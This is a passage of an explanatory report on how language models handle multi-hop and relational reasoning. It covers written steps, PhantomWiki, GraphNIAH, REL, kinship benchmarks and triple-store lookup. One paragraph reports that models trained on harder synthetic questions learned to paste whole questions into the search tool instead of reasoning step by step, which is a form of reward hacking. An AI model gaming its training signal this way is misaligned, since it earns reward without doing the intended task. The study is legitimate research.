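Writing the bridge down avoids this problem, because the next pass starts from the first layer and has only one hop to complete. In Guo and colleagues' small network, six hops in one pass would take seven layers. Two layers would be enough if the network wrote down each result and used a separate pass for each hop.

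Written steps also help with branching. In the random graph, a model can list AB's neighbours, list the neighbours of one of them, and cross off AB and anything directly linked to AB. The model then doesn't have to track several branches in a single pass.

Self-ask, the prompt format that Press and colleagues introduced, makes the model divide the question up explicitly. For the Jaws question, the model would write the following:

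1. A follow-up question, "Who directed Jaws?", with the answer "Steven Spielberg".
2. Another follow-up question, "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?", with the answer "1946".
3. The final answer, "1946".

Press and colleagues found self-ask more accurate than a plain chain of thought. Its follow-up questions also make good search queries, since the second one names Spielberg. Sending them to a search engine raised accuracy further.

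### Invented families

To measure what written steps add, researchers need questions of any length about facts that no model could have seen. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates them automatically. It invents a population, arranges it into family trees, adds random friendships and gives everyone a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then fills in templates to write a short article about each person. The articles for 50 people come to about 16,000 tokens, and the program can create a world of a million people in about four hours.

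A grammar, here a set of rules for filling in placeholders, produces the questions. One rule replaces "[person]" with either a name or "the [relation] of [person]". Since the longer option contains another "[person]", the program can apply the rule as often as it likes:

- Who is [person]?
- Who is the nephew of [person]?
- Who is the nephew of the friend of [person]?
- Who is the nephew of the friend of David?

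The answers come from Prolog, a programming language for logic. Prolog receives all the facts about the world along with rules such as this one:

`nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).`

Under the rule, Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. Prolog returns everyone who fits the question, so the answer key is complete. The articles mention siblings and sons but never nephews, so "nephew" counts as two reasoning steps, while "second cousin" counts as five.

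Many questions have several correct answers, so F1 here compares lists of names instead of words.

Gong and colleagues put either all the articles in the prompt or only the four whose embeddings were closest to the question's. In both cases, they asked for the answer either directly or after written steps. They also tested the model with tools for opening an article by name and searching for a word, and had it write a thought before each use. These are the average F1 scores for two of the four models.

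| Model and number of people | All articles, direct | All articles, steps | Four articles, direct | Four articles, steps | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 | 27 | 51 | 21 | 14 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, 500 | 17 | 41 | 14 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, 5,000 | too long | too long | 10 | 7 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 50 | 26 | 48 | 18 | 20 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 500 | 12 | 26 | 11 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 5,000 | too long | too long | 8 | 9 | 31 |

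With all 50 articles in the prompt, written steps nearly doubled both models' scores. Part of that gain may come from the worked examples, which only the step-by-step prompt included. These examples showed the models how to set out their steps and also what some relations mean. One goes from Virgil Hackworth to his mother, to her mother, to that woman's sister, and then to the sister's job as an actuary. Another explains that an uncle is the brother of a parent.

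Writing out reasoning steps helped little when a model had only four articles, and it lowered GPT-4o's scores. If a question asks about the nephew of David's friend, a single search before any reasoning can find David's article but not the friend's, because only David's article names the friend. With four articles, F1 was close to zero on questions that required five or more steps. With every article in the prompt, F1 didn't fall that low until questions required about 15 steps.

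Tools let the model search again after each step. For example, to find the children of Stacia Toombs's sibling, it can open Stacia's article, read that the sibling is Shelli Beltran, and then open Shelli's article. With tools, GPT-4o's score fell only two points when the population grew from 50 to 5,000. Llama did better with tools than with 500 articles in its prompt, even though the prompt contained everything it needed. The extra articles evidently made the relevant ones harder to find or use.

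DeepSeek-R1-32B, an early reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning even when the prompt gave it no examples of steps. Without those examples, it scored 42 on the 50-person world, well above the other models, but only 18 on the 500-person world. With tools it scored 5, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the model being poor at calling them.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date. The weakness of a single search should last longer, because even a better model can't search for a name it hasn't read yet.

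### Practice on invented worlds

A program can generate an endless supply of such questions with exact answers at almost no cost, so they also work as training material. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 PhantomWiki questions, with all the articles in the prompt, and then tested them on real benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The F1 score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. These gains are large partly because the model started with low scores, such as 14 on MuSiQue.

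The model can't have memorised useful facts from this training, because everyone in it was fictional, but it might have learned to format its answers correctly. To check, the researchers trained models with a reward only for putting an answer between the right tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA from 2 to 43, so a large gain for this model is weak evidence of better reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose only from 36 to 38, which makes its larger gains from the original training more convincing.

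The models may have learned something more general than following relations, such as working through a problem in order. Training on invented arithmetic problems, which involve quantities rather than links between people or places, also raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on HotpotQA from 36 to 48. As training went on, the models' written reasoning on MuSiQue contained the correct intermediate answers more often, even though only the final answer earned a reward.

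Copying worked solutions to the arithmetic problems helped less. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's HotpotQA score to 40 and didn't help the larger Qwen3-1.7B, though both models became much better at the arithmetic.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, September 2026) took the articles out of the prompt and trained models to search for them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44 to 64 on HotpotQA and from 25 to 45 on MuSiQue. It also learned to search more on longer chains, roughly in line with the number of hops. Phi-4-mini, another of the models, improved without learning this.

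On benchmarks built from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the real training questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57 after training on those questions and 52 after training on questions about invented worlds. On newer benchmarks, training on invented worlds gave better results.

The researchers also found that models can learn less from harder questions. When the researchers added conditions such as "whose hobby is reading" to some questions, the models learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, where the rare details matched the right article. The models stopped breaking the question into steps, which made them perform worse on real benchmarks.

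### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each written step wrong with probability $p$, regardless of how the other steps went, and any wrong step spoils the answer. As in the argument behind MuSiQue's filter, the chances of success multiply, so all $k$ steps succeed with probability

$$P(k) = (1-p)^k.$$

With an error rate of $p = 0.05$ per step, a model gets all four steps of a four-step question right $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the time. This falls to 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. To answer 90% of ten-step questions correctly, the model needs an error rate of about 1% per step.

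Latent answering doesn't follow this formula. The table shows Kimi's accuracy on in-prompt chains and compares it with accuracy on chains one hop shorter.

| Hops | Accuracy | As a share of the accuracy at one hop fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 81% | 82% |
| Five | 58% | 72% |
| Six | 29% | 50% |

Each extra hop carries a higher risk of error than the one before, which is why the last column is not constant. We would expect this if the network were running out of layers that can perform another hop. The risk should be closer to constant with written steps, because each step starts a new pass through the layers.

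Some steps are still harder than others, depending on where the needed facts appear in the prompt. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) varied the positions of the two paragraphs needed to answer each MuSiQue question within a set of 18. Ministral 8B got 29.7% right when both were in the first six, 18.7% when both were in the middle six, and 21.5% with one in each. The mixed score is closer to the lower figure, which they call a "weakest link effect".

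But independent errors at each step would produce a similar result. If position affects both steps equally, the chance of success per step is $\sqrt{0.297} \approx 0.545$ near the beginning and $\sqrt{0.187} \approx 0.432$ in the middle. Multiplying these gives 23.6%, only two points above the observed score, so the evidence for a special effect in this model is weak. The results do show that the position of a fact changes how often a model uses it.

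The formula also assumes that a model never notices its mistakes. Suppose it checks every step, catches a wrong one with probability $c$ and then tries again, but never rejects a correct one. An attempt ends in an undetected error with probability $p(1-c)$, and leads to another attempt with probability $pc$. Adding up over all the attempts gives an error rate per step of

$$p' = p(1-c)\left(1 + pc + (pc)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

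If the model catches 80% of its errors, a 5% error rate per step falls to about 1%. A four-step chain then succeeds 96% of the time, and a twenty-step chain 81%.

Backtracking lets a model correct a mistake it finds at a later step. If the task is to name someone's grandchild and the model reaches a person with no children, it can return to its last choice and try another branch. This is easier when the facts are in the prompt, because the model can check them by rereading. If it recalls a fact from memory instead, a second attempt uses the same weights and may repeat the error.

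Errors that share a cause also break the assumption of independence, but in a less helpful way. A model that treats a cousin as a sibling's child will get every cousin wrong, and checking its answers against the same definition won't reveal the mistake. Some wrong steps, however, don't change the final answer. A model that picks the wrong brother will usually still find the right mother.

### Reasoning models in late 2026

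Reasoning models often check their work and backtrack without being told to, and on short chains this can work very well. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, did at least as well with 18 paragraphs as with only the two it needed, though on one of the two question sets it wrote about six times as much text to do so.

Longer routes through a branching network are still difficult. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026) tested eight models with reasoning on papers published after the models' training data ended. The prompt lists which papers cite which and is padded to about 200,000 tokens with unrelated material such as code or books. The model has to say whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another, choose which of four papers such a chain can reach, or count all the papers within reach. Each paper can have several links, so the model must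 search for the route.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three kinds of question. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Three hops | 31 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested (75% at seven hops) | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 63–66% | 34–42% |

Several models seem to have stopped searching too soon. From 15 hops on, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right paper out of four 68% of the time, but only 14% of the time when Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct. It also wrote only about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The compounding formula doesn't describe this kind of failure, because the model stops before taking most of the steps.

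Counting requires a model to visit every connected paper, so it resembles a long series of small steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash counted correctly 79% of the time for groups of 100 papers and 25% for groups of 250. If the risk of error per paper were constant, accuracy at 250 would be $0.79^{2.5}$, or about 55%. The risk seems to grow with the size of the search, even though the prompts were about the same length. But each measured accuracy probably comes from only a few dozen questions.

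Asking for more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 38% on the low setting to 48% on high, while producing eight times as much text. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% on low, 75% on medium and 66% on high, but these differences could easily be chance.

Tran and Saparov didn't test Claude models or GPT-6 Astra. Astra's perfect score on the ten-hop lookup task suggests it may do considerably better here, but a citation search also requires choosing among branches and tracking whether any remain untried.

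## Relations that tie many things together at once

Each link in a citation network joins two papers, so even a 31-hop route consists of steps from one paper to the next. Other relations join three or more things at once, and a model can't always follow them by hopping from one thing to another.

A stairway light with two switches is a small example. The light is on when the switches are in different positions.

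| Bottom switch | Top switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Down | Down | Off |

When two switches control one light, knowing the position of only one switch isn't enough to tell whether the light is on. The answer depends on both positions together, so there is no hop from either switch alone to the light.

With a third switch, the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. A model could work out the result for two switches, write it down, and then combine it with the third. Written steps can therefore break a large relation into smaller ones, but each step still needs two inputs.

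Language models may handle chains of two-way relationships better than relationships that tie many things together at once. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models pairs of facts such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then altered the models' internal states. They found that the models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link between two people and combined the links when a question required it. This is enough to identify Alice as Carol's grandmother, but separate links can't always represent a relationship among three or more things. The study tested only relationships between two things, so we don't know how the models would store larger ones.

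### Relational and operand complexity

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark that varies how many items a relation joins. The paper defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent items that a solver must handle at once to apply a relation. If we count only the switches, the stairway light has a complexity of 2 and the three-switch version has a complexity of 3.

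Operand complexity is how hard it is to identify or work out each item. Adding two 20-digit numbers has the same relational complexity as adding two one-digit numbers, but higher operand complexity.

Relational complexity is an idea from psychology, and REL illustrates it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing. If every shape is the same, the solver needs to remember only one (complexity 1). If the two known shapes in a row determine the third, the solver needs both (complexity 2). If the missing shape has to fit both its row and its column, the solver needs two shapes from each (complexity 4).

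REL uses numbers instead of shapes and offers eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. One puzzle has the rows "723, 38, 761", "152, 204, 356" and "233, 279, ?". The last number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the answer is 512.

The table gives scores from the project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, averaged across puzzle sizes. The last three rules use three-dimensional grids.

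| Rule for the missing number | Relational complexity | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers in a row are the same | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount | 2 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | 54% | 59% | 80% |
| The last number combines all the others in its row | Length of the row | 17% | 24% | 28% |
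| Sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 54% | 51% | 59% |
| Sum of the neighbouring numbers, modulo 7 | 6 | 11% | 12% | 11% |

On the largest puzzles with reordered rows (30×30), Claude and Gemini scored about 12%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by nearly 40%. On 9×9 row-sum puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 21% and the other two scored near chance. All three failed on larger row-sum puzzles.

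Grid size alone can't explain these failures, because the models still scored at least 91% on the fixed-amount rule when the grid held 900 numbers. When the rule always used four earlier numbers, scores rose from 56–64% on the smallest grids to 77–87% on the largest, probably because a larger grid contains more examples of the rule.

### Why the larger row-sum puzzles are harder

The row-sum rule has a complication that the 723 example doesn't show. Each column has a hidden sign, so its numbers are either added or subtracted. In a puzzle with $n$ columns, every complete row $i$ satisfies

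$$s_1a_{i1} + s_2a_{i2} + \dots + s_{n-1}a_{i,n-1} = a_{in},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and each sign $s_j$ is either +1 or −1. There are four possible sign patterns for a puzzle with three columns, 256 for nine columns and more than 500 million for 30. A larger puzzle therefore has more numbers to combine and also a rule that is harder to find. A model that adds perfectly would still fail if it couldn't find the signs.

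A short program could find the $n-1$ signs, because each of the $n-1$ complete rows gives a linear equation for them, and standard software can solve these equations almost instantly. Fesser and colleagues didn't report giving the models a programming tool for these puzzles.

The complexity REL assigns to adding up a row is also debatable. REL gives a complexity of only 2 to checking whether 50 molecules share a chemical formula, because the solver can remember the formula and compare one molecule at a time. Similarly, a solver that knows the signs can keep a running total and add one number at a time, so it doesn't need to hold the whole row at once.

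The puzzles with reordered rows can also be solved step by step, by checking which possible answer appears in another row but not in the incomplete one. Fesser and colleagues read Claude's answers to these puzzles and found that it often cycled through several rules until it ran out of tokens. When it did settle on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude could then almost always find the missing number. These failures came from choosing a rule too slowly, so they aren't good evidence that Claude couldn't relate 30 numbers at once.

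REL reports no human scores for its tasks. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, describes them as relatively simple for humans. That may be true of the small puzzles, but few people could find 29 hidden signs without a computer.

### Linked species and interacting mutations

REL's main biology task is about homoplasy, in which distantly related species share a feature they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The prompt contains the species' DNA sequences and their family tree. The model must decide whether some of the species share a stretch of DNA in this way and, if so, list exactly those species. Fesser and colleagues measure relational complexity by the number of species that share the stretch.

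Average accuracy fell from 35% with four linked species to 1% with 25. But an answer counts as wrong if it leaves out even one species, so accuracy would fall even if models considered each species separately. An accuracy of 35% with four species corresponds to about a 77% chance of getting each one right, if the errors are independent. The table shows the accuracy this would give for larger groups.

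| Linked species | Average accuracy | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.1% |

The measured decline is less steep than independent errors would produce, so it can be explained without assuming any special difficulty in handling many species at once. Giving partial credit for each species would be more informative.

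Fesser and colleagues also compared the number of species with other possible causes. It accounted for 24% of the explainable variation in Claude's results, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next strongest factor accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively, and was prompt length only for Gemini. This is good evidence that long prompts aren't the main problem, but the number of linked species also determines how long the correct answer is.

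Operand complexity matters too. No model scored above 3% when the shared stretch made up less than 5% of the sequence, but the models scored between 16% and 31% when it made up 25–30%.

The *Falsification logbook* points out that accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as more species are linked. It averaged only 15% with two species, less than half the score with four, possibly because the two-species questions included more of the very short shared stretches. The logbook comes from Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a challenge in which coding agents check the claims of conference papers. It rejects six of REL's claims after rechecking the arithmetic, without rerunning any of the models. Some of its objections are minor, but the project page's figures confirm the one about accuracy.

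A second biology task is closer to the stairway light. The model sees a protein's measured fitness with every combination of two to six mutations and has to choose the best description of how they interact. For two mutations, the interaction is

$$f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00},$$

where $f_{10}$ is the fitness with only the first mutation, $f_{11}$ with both, and so on. The result is zero if the mutations' effects simply add up. For the light, with 1 for on and 0 for off, it is −2. Larger groups can have further interactions that no combination of single and paired effects explains.

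Depending on the protein, GPT-5.2 scored 77–83% with two mutations, 16–35% with three, 40–47% with four and 7–12% with six. Guessing would score 25% on the questions with three or more mutations, so inability alone can't explain the lowest scores. The model must have given certain wrong answers too often or given unusable ones. The number of measurements also grows with the number of mutations, from four to 64, so this task doesn't isolate the effect of complexity either.

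### More tokens, written steps and a chemistry toolkit

Fesser and colleagues tried several ways to improve the scores. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 added about two to three percentage points on the number puzzles, or only two to four more correct answers out of 125. On the chemistry tasks, the average change was 0.4 points.

Telling a model to do the biology task in four written steps, from finding shared stretches to checking the family tree, raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four linked species and from 15% to 25% with ten, but left it at 5% with 25. Counting the best of five answers to each question helped little. On questions with ten linked species, GPT-5.2 succeeded 20% of the time. If its errors were independent across attempts, at least one of five answers would be right about 67% of the time, but the score stayed at 20%. The failures on these questions therefore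 seem systematic, although the test used only 15 questions at each level.

REL tested tools on one chemistry task. The model receives some of the isomers of a formula (molecules that share the formula but have different structures) and has to list the missing ones, of which there are 29 on average. With RDKit, a standard toolkit for reading and comparing molecules, GPT-5.4 found about 9% of the missing isomers on average (mean recall 0.094).

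Tools may still help with such problems. GPT-5.4 wasn't tested without RDKit, so we can't tell whether the toolkit made any difference. RDKit also doesn't generate every possible isomer, which is the hardest part. Fesser and colleagues used a different program, Surge, to generate the answers. A fairer test would give the model Surge or let it write its own program.

The other chemistry tasks are weak evidence that relational complexity is the cause. The average score was 65.7% for checking whether molecules share a formula, 38.1% for finding their largest common fragment, and 26.0% for listing missing isomers. About 70% of the total drop came between the first two tasks, which both have a relational complexity of 2. GPT-5.2 scored 50% on the first task, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, even though the task has low relational complexity.

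### Does REL show a lasting limit?

Fesser and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries failed many of these problems, and they conclude that current models have an intrinsic difficulty holding many items together. But the test conditions may have kept the models from using written steps effectively.

OpenAI allows GPT-5.2 to produce up to 128,000 tokens, nearly eight times REL's highest limit. *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default setting for reasoning effort. Fesser and colleagues don't report which setting they used, and in their sample puzzle prompts they tell the model to return only the missing number. If GPT-5.2 ran with the default setting, a higher token limit would have made little difference, because the model wouldn't have been writing out its reasoning.

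Its results on small puzzles make this more plausible. With three columns and five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 solved only 25% of the row-sum puzzles and Claude 21%. A model that wrote out its work should have solved these easily, since there were only two numbers to add or subtract and four sign patterns to try.

Some evidence suggests that models represent larger relations internally. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) reports patterns in hidden states that correspond to relations among three to six items, in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Finding such a pattern, like finding a readable bridge entity, doesn't prove that the model uses it to answer.

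All three models in REL's main tests date from late 2025, and OpenAI now calls GPT-5.2 a previous frontier model. There seem to be no published REL scores for GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026. Testing them at high reasoning effort, with and without a programming tool, would be useful. Until then, REL is better evidence of what older models couldn't do with limited written reasoning than of what current models can't do.

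### Family relationships

Most family relationships are chains of links between two people, such as parent and child. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, along with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, could find every pair of people in a family with a given relationship. PhantomWiki's questions, by contrast, are about one person's relatives. To identify grandsons, for example, the models in Sun and colleagues' test had to produce a grid with a 1 wherever one person was another's grandson and a 0 everywhere else.

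Each cell gives the F1 scores for families of 10, 20 and 40 people, in that order.

| Relationship | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 52, 60, 67 | 54, 53, 59 | 80, 98, 89 |
| Grandson | 7, 0, 0 | 18, 0, 0 | 78, 92, 0 |
| Aunt | 2, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0 | 98, 83, 0 |
| Paternal great-aunt | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0 | 39, 37, 0 |

R1 could have gotten some relationships right in the largest families and still scored zero, because So and colleagues gave a zero to any answer that was incomplete or badly formatted. A grid for 40 people has 1,600 entries, and R1 often ran out of tokens before finishing. The sister question needed only 40 entries, one per person, and R1 scored 89 on it.

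The low scores for great-aunts may also come partly from the definition. As written, it includes the sisters of either grandfather but leaves out the sisters of the father's mother, whom most people would call paternal great-aunts. The sample prompt, about grandsons, names the relationship without defining it. If the great-aunt prompt did the same, a model using the ordinary meaning would lose marks.

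Newer models can answer simpler kinship questions without writing out any steps. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models a few facts about a family and asked how two people were related. Each of the 500 questions had one version in ordinary words and another with invented words that the prompt defined, such as "wug" for siblings.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words |
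|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B's scores are low partly because it often used words the scoring didn't accept, such as "grandchild". But the other three models nearly always gave an acceptable kind of answer, so format doesn't fully explain the difference between the columns. In one question, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent. All four models correctly called Adam Iris's son-in-law when the question used ordinary words, but none did when it used invented ones.

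When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scored 99.6% with ordinary words and 99.8% with invented ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.6% and 84.8%. This suggests that models rely heavily on familiar wording when they answer immediately, but can apply a new definition if they reason first.

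## Extracting relations and looking them up exactly

In exact lookup, a program combines the facts. This requires the facts as triples and the question as a query, and language models now often produce both.

### From three sentences to an answer

Take these three sentences:

- Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*.
- Spielberg was born in Cincinnati.
- Cincinnati is a city in Ohio.

Suppose the question is "In which US state was the director of Jaws born?" A typical system would answer it in six steps:

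1. **Find the entities.** A model marks "Steven Spielberg", "Jaws", "Spielberg", "Cincinnati" and "Ohio".
2. **Extract the triples.** The model writes (Jaws, director, Steven Spielberg), (Spielberg, birthplace, Cincinnati) and (Cincinnati, state, Ohio). It has to reverse the order of the first sentence, because "director" runs from the film to the person.
3. **Merge the names.** The model, or a separate matching program, decides that "Steven Spielberg" and "Spielberg" are the same person.
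4. **Translate the question.** The model writes a query in which letters stand for the unknown items:

   `return z where (Jaws, director, x) and (x, birthplace, y) and (y, state, z)`

5. **Join the triples.** A program looks for values that satisfy all three conditions together. It finds that x is Steven Spielberg, y is Cincinnati and z is Ohio.
6. **Return the answer.** The program returns "Ohio", which a model may put into a sentence.

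The model still interprets the sentences and the question. The first three steps happen once, when someone builds the store, and the same triples can serve many questions. With an existing database such as Wikidata, the model only has to translate the question and match the names in it to the right entries.

### What exact lookup guarantees, and where it breaks

If the triples and the query are right, the answer is right, regardless of how obscure the entities are, how many other facts the store holds or how many hops the question takes. The program can also list the triples it used, and correcting one immediately corrects every answer that depends on it.

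"Exact" describes the matching, however, and not the truth of what is in the store.

| Failure | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A missing triple | The store lacks (Cincinnati, state, Ohio) | No answer |
| A wrong relation label | "Spielberg grew up in Phoenix" becomes (Spielberg, birthplace, Phoenix) | Arizona, perhaps alongside Ohio |
| An unmerged name | "Steven Spielberg" and "Spielberg" remain two people | No answer |
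| A mistranslated question | The query has "producer" in place of "director" | The state where one of the film's producers was born |

An empty result at least shows the user that something went wrong. Wrong labels and mistranslated questions are more dangerous because they lead to wrong answers that look like right ones. Merging too many names has the same effect. If a store treats two people called John Smith as one, a query can start from one man's film and end at the other's birthplace. Missing triples can also cause silent errors in counting questions, since the program returns a number that is too low.

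Some facts don't fit into a triple. (Buddy Hield, team, Sacramento Kings) stopped being true in 2022, but a plain triple has no place for a date. Wikidata attaches extra fields, such as start and end dates, to its triples. A store of plain triples loses this information, along with anything else in the source text that the extraction left out.

A longer chain is more likely to need a triple missing from the store, just as a longer series of written steps is more likely to contain an error. If each needed triple is present with probability $r$, independently of the others, a $k$-hop chain is complete with probability $r^k$. With $r = 0.9$, a three-hop chain is complete 73% of the time and a four-hop chain 66%. For three-hop chains to be complete 90% of the time, the store would need about 96.5% of the triples.

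But a lookup that needs a missing triple fails every time until someone adds the triple, whereas a model that makes an error in its written steps may get the question right on a second attempt. Adding the triple fixes every question that needs it.

Gaps in real databases are unlikely to be independent, because databases cover famous people and places better than obscure ones. Suppose half of all chains run through well-covered entities with no missing triples, and the other half through obscure ones with 80% of their triples. Average coverage is still 90%, and 76% of three-hop chains are complete. But among chains through obscure entities, only 51% are complete, and those entities are the ones a model is least likely to know about already.

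### Turning a story into a graph

Kinship questions often ask for a relation rather than an entity. For example, a story may state that Tom is Ben's son and Ben is Ann's brother, and the question may be how Tom is related to Ann. No stored triple contains the answer, so the system also needs a rule for nephews, like the one in PhantomWiki.

Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) describe Path-of-Thoughts, a system for such questions, in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*. A language model reads the story once and extracts a graph, along with the two people in the question. An ordinary search program then finds every path between them. Finally, either the model or a logic solver called Clingo works out the relation along each path. Clingo applies rules that human experts wrote.

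They tested it on CLUTRR, about 1,000 English family stories that take two to ten hops, and on StepGame, which describes the positions of objects. They compared it with LLM-ASP, an earlier system that also has a model extract facts for a solver but doesn't search for paths. They ran GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Method | GPT-4o, StepGame (ten hops) | GPT-4o, CLUTRR | GPT-5 minimal, StepGame | GPT-5 minimal, CLUTRR | GPT-5 medium, StepGame | GPT-5 medium, CLUTRR |
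|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no examples | 38% | 46% | 28% | 29% | 81% | 73% |
| Model alone, chain of thought | 40% | 58% | 61% | 55% | 82% | 70% |
| Path-of-Thoughts, model reasons | 49% | 62% | 69% | 65% | 84% | 72% |
| LLM-ASP | 72% | 57% | 82% | 2% | 88% | 44% |
| Path-of-Thoughts, solver reasons | 86% | 68% | 88% | 65% | 88% | 72% |

With the solver, Path-of-Thoughts scored 86% to 88% on ten-hop StepGame questions in all three set-ups. GPT-4o could therefore extract the positions well enough, but when it also had to combine them, it got only 40% of the questions right. GPT-5 at medium effort could do most of the combining itself, so the graph added about six points on StepGame and nothing on CLUTRR.

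So the graph mostly replaced reasoning that a stronger model can do by writing out more steps. It still saves computation. On three-hop StepGame questions, GPT-4o wrote an average of 56 tokens when a solver did the reasoning and 235 when it used a chain of thought.

Faulty reference answers probably hide some differences between methods. On three-hop StepGame questions, every method that used GPT-5 at medium effort scored about 89%, and Path-of-Thoughts with a solver scored 88% with GPT-4o. Such different methods would be unlikely to level off at nearly the same score unless about a tenth of the questions had faulty reference answers. Zhang and colleagues found incorrect and incomplete answers in the datasets.

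The scoring may also slightly favour Path-of-Thoughts, which can return a different relation for each path and is marked right if any of them is right. Judging by the results for stories with different numbers of paths, using only the shortest path would lower the CLUTRR score with GPT-4o and the solver from 68% to about 65%.

Searching for paths made little difference to the solver, which scored 67% on CLUTRR when given the whole extracted graph. The lead over LLM-ASP therefore probably comes from better extraction. The path search helped much more when GPT-4o did the reasoning. Removing it lowered the CLUTRR score from 62% to 51%, because a path contains only the facts that connect the two people and leaves out distractors.

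With GPT-5 on minimal effort, LLM-ASP scored 2%, while the same model and the same kind of solver scored 65% with the Path-of-Thoughts prompts. LLM-ASP's extraction step therefore probably gave the solver unusable facts.

To measure extraction separately, Zhang and colleagues built 1,000 stories of 20 sentences each from a pool of 100 StepGame sentences. GPT-4 Turbo extracted everything correctly in 95.9% of stories with their prompt, compared with 74% with a simple one. If errors are independent, those figures correspond to 99.8% and 98.5% per sentence, so a difference of about one point per sentence grows to about 22 points over a whole story.

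Sentences about the positions of objects are much more regular than ordinary prose. In the CLUTRR stories, common errors were a missing relation, the wrong person and the wrong gender. A gender error alone can change "nephew" to "niece".

Another test added errors to correct family graphs. The solver handled them well when it followed paths, but when it received the whole graph, contradictions away from the path could disrupt it. The added errors left intact the facts that the answer depended on, so the test shows that path search protects against irrelevant errors, not against a wrong triple on the path.

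### Where the rules come from

Other systems divide the work between model and solver differently. In LINC, the model translates each statement into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. Zhang and colleagues consider LINC limited to fairly short statements, which a model can translate reliably. Logic-LM uses a similar translation for several kinds of problem, including puzzles whose answer must satisfy a list of constraints. DSR-LM learns its rules from examples, so people don't have to write them, but it requires a lot of extra training.

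The need to write rules is a practical limit on all such systems. Chinese has more than 500 kinship titles, some of which depend on who is older. Zhang and colleagues did not try to write solver rules for them, and instead let the model reason along the paths. GPT-4o then answered 71% of 73 Chinese kinship questions correctly, compared with 68% using chain of thought, a difference of two questions.

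A question like the one about Spielberg's home state doesn't need such rules, because each hop corresponds to a stored triple. The main difficulty is producing the right lookups.

### Training a model to look facts up

A model can learn to make lookups while it writes. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to do this at Cornell University, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Before writing Napoleon's date of birth, for example, such a model writes a call like `lookup(Napoleon, birth date)`. A program fetches the date and inserts it into the text, and the model continues writing.

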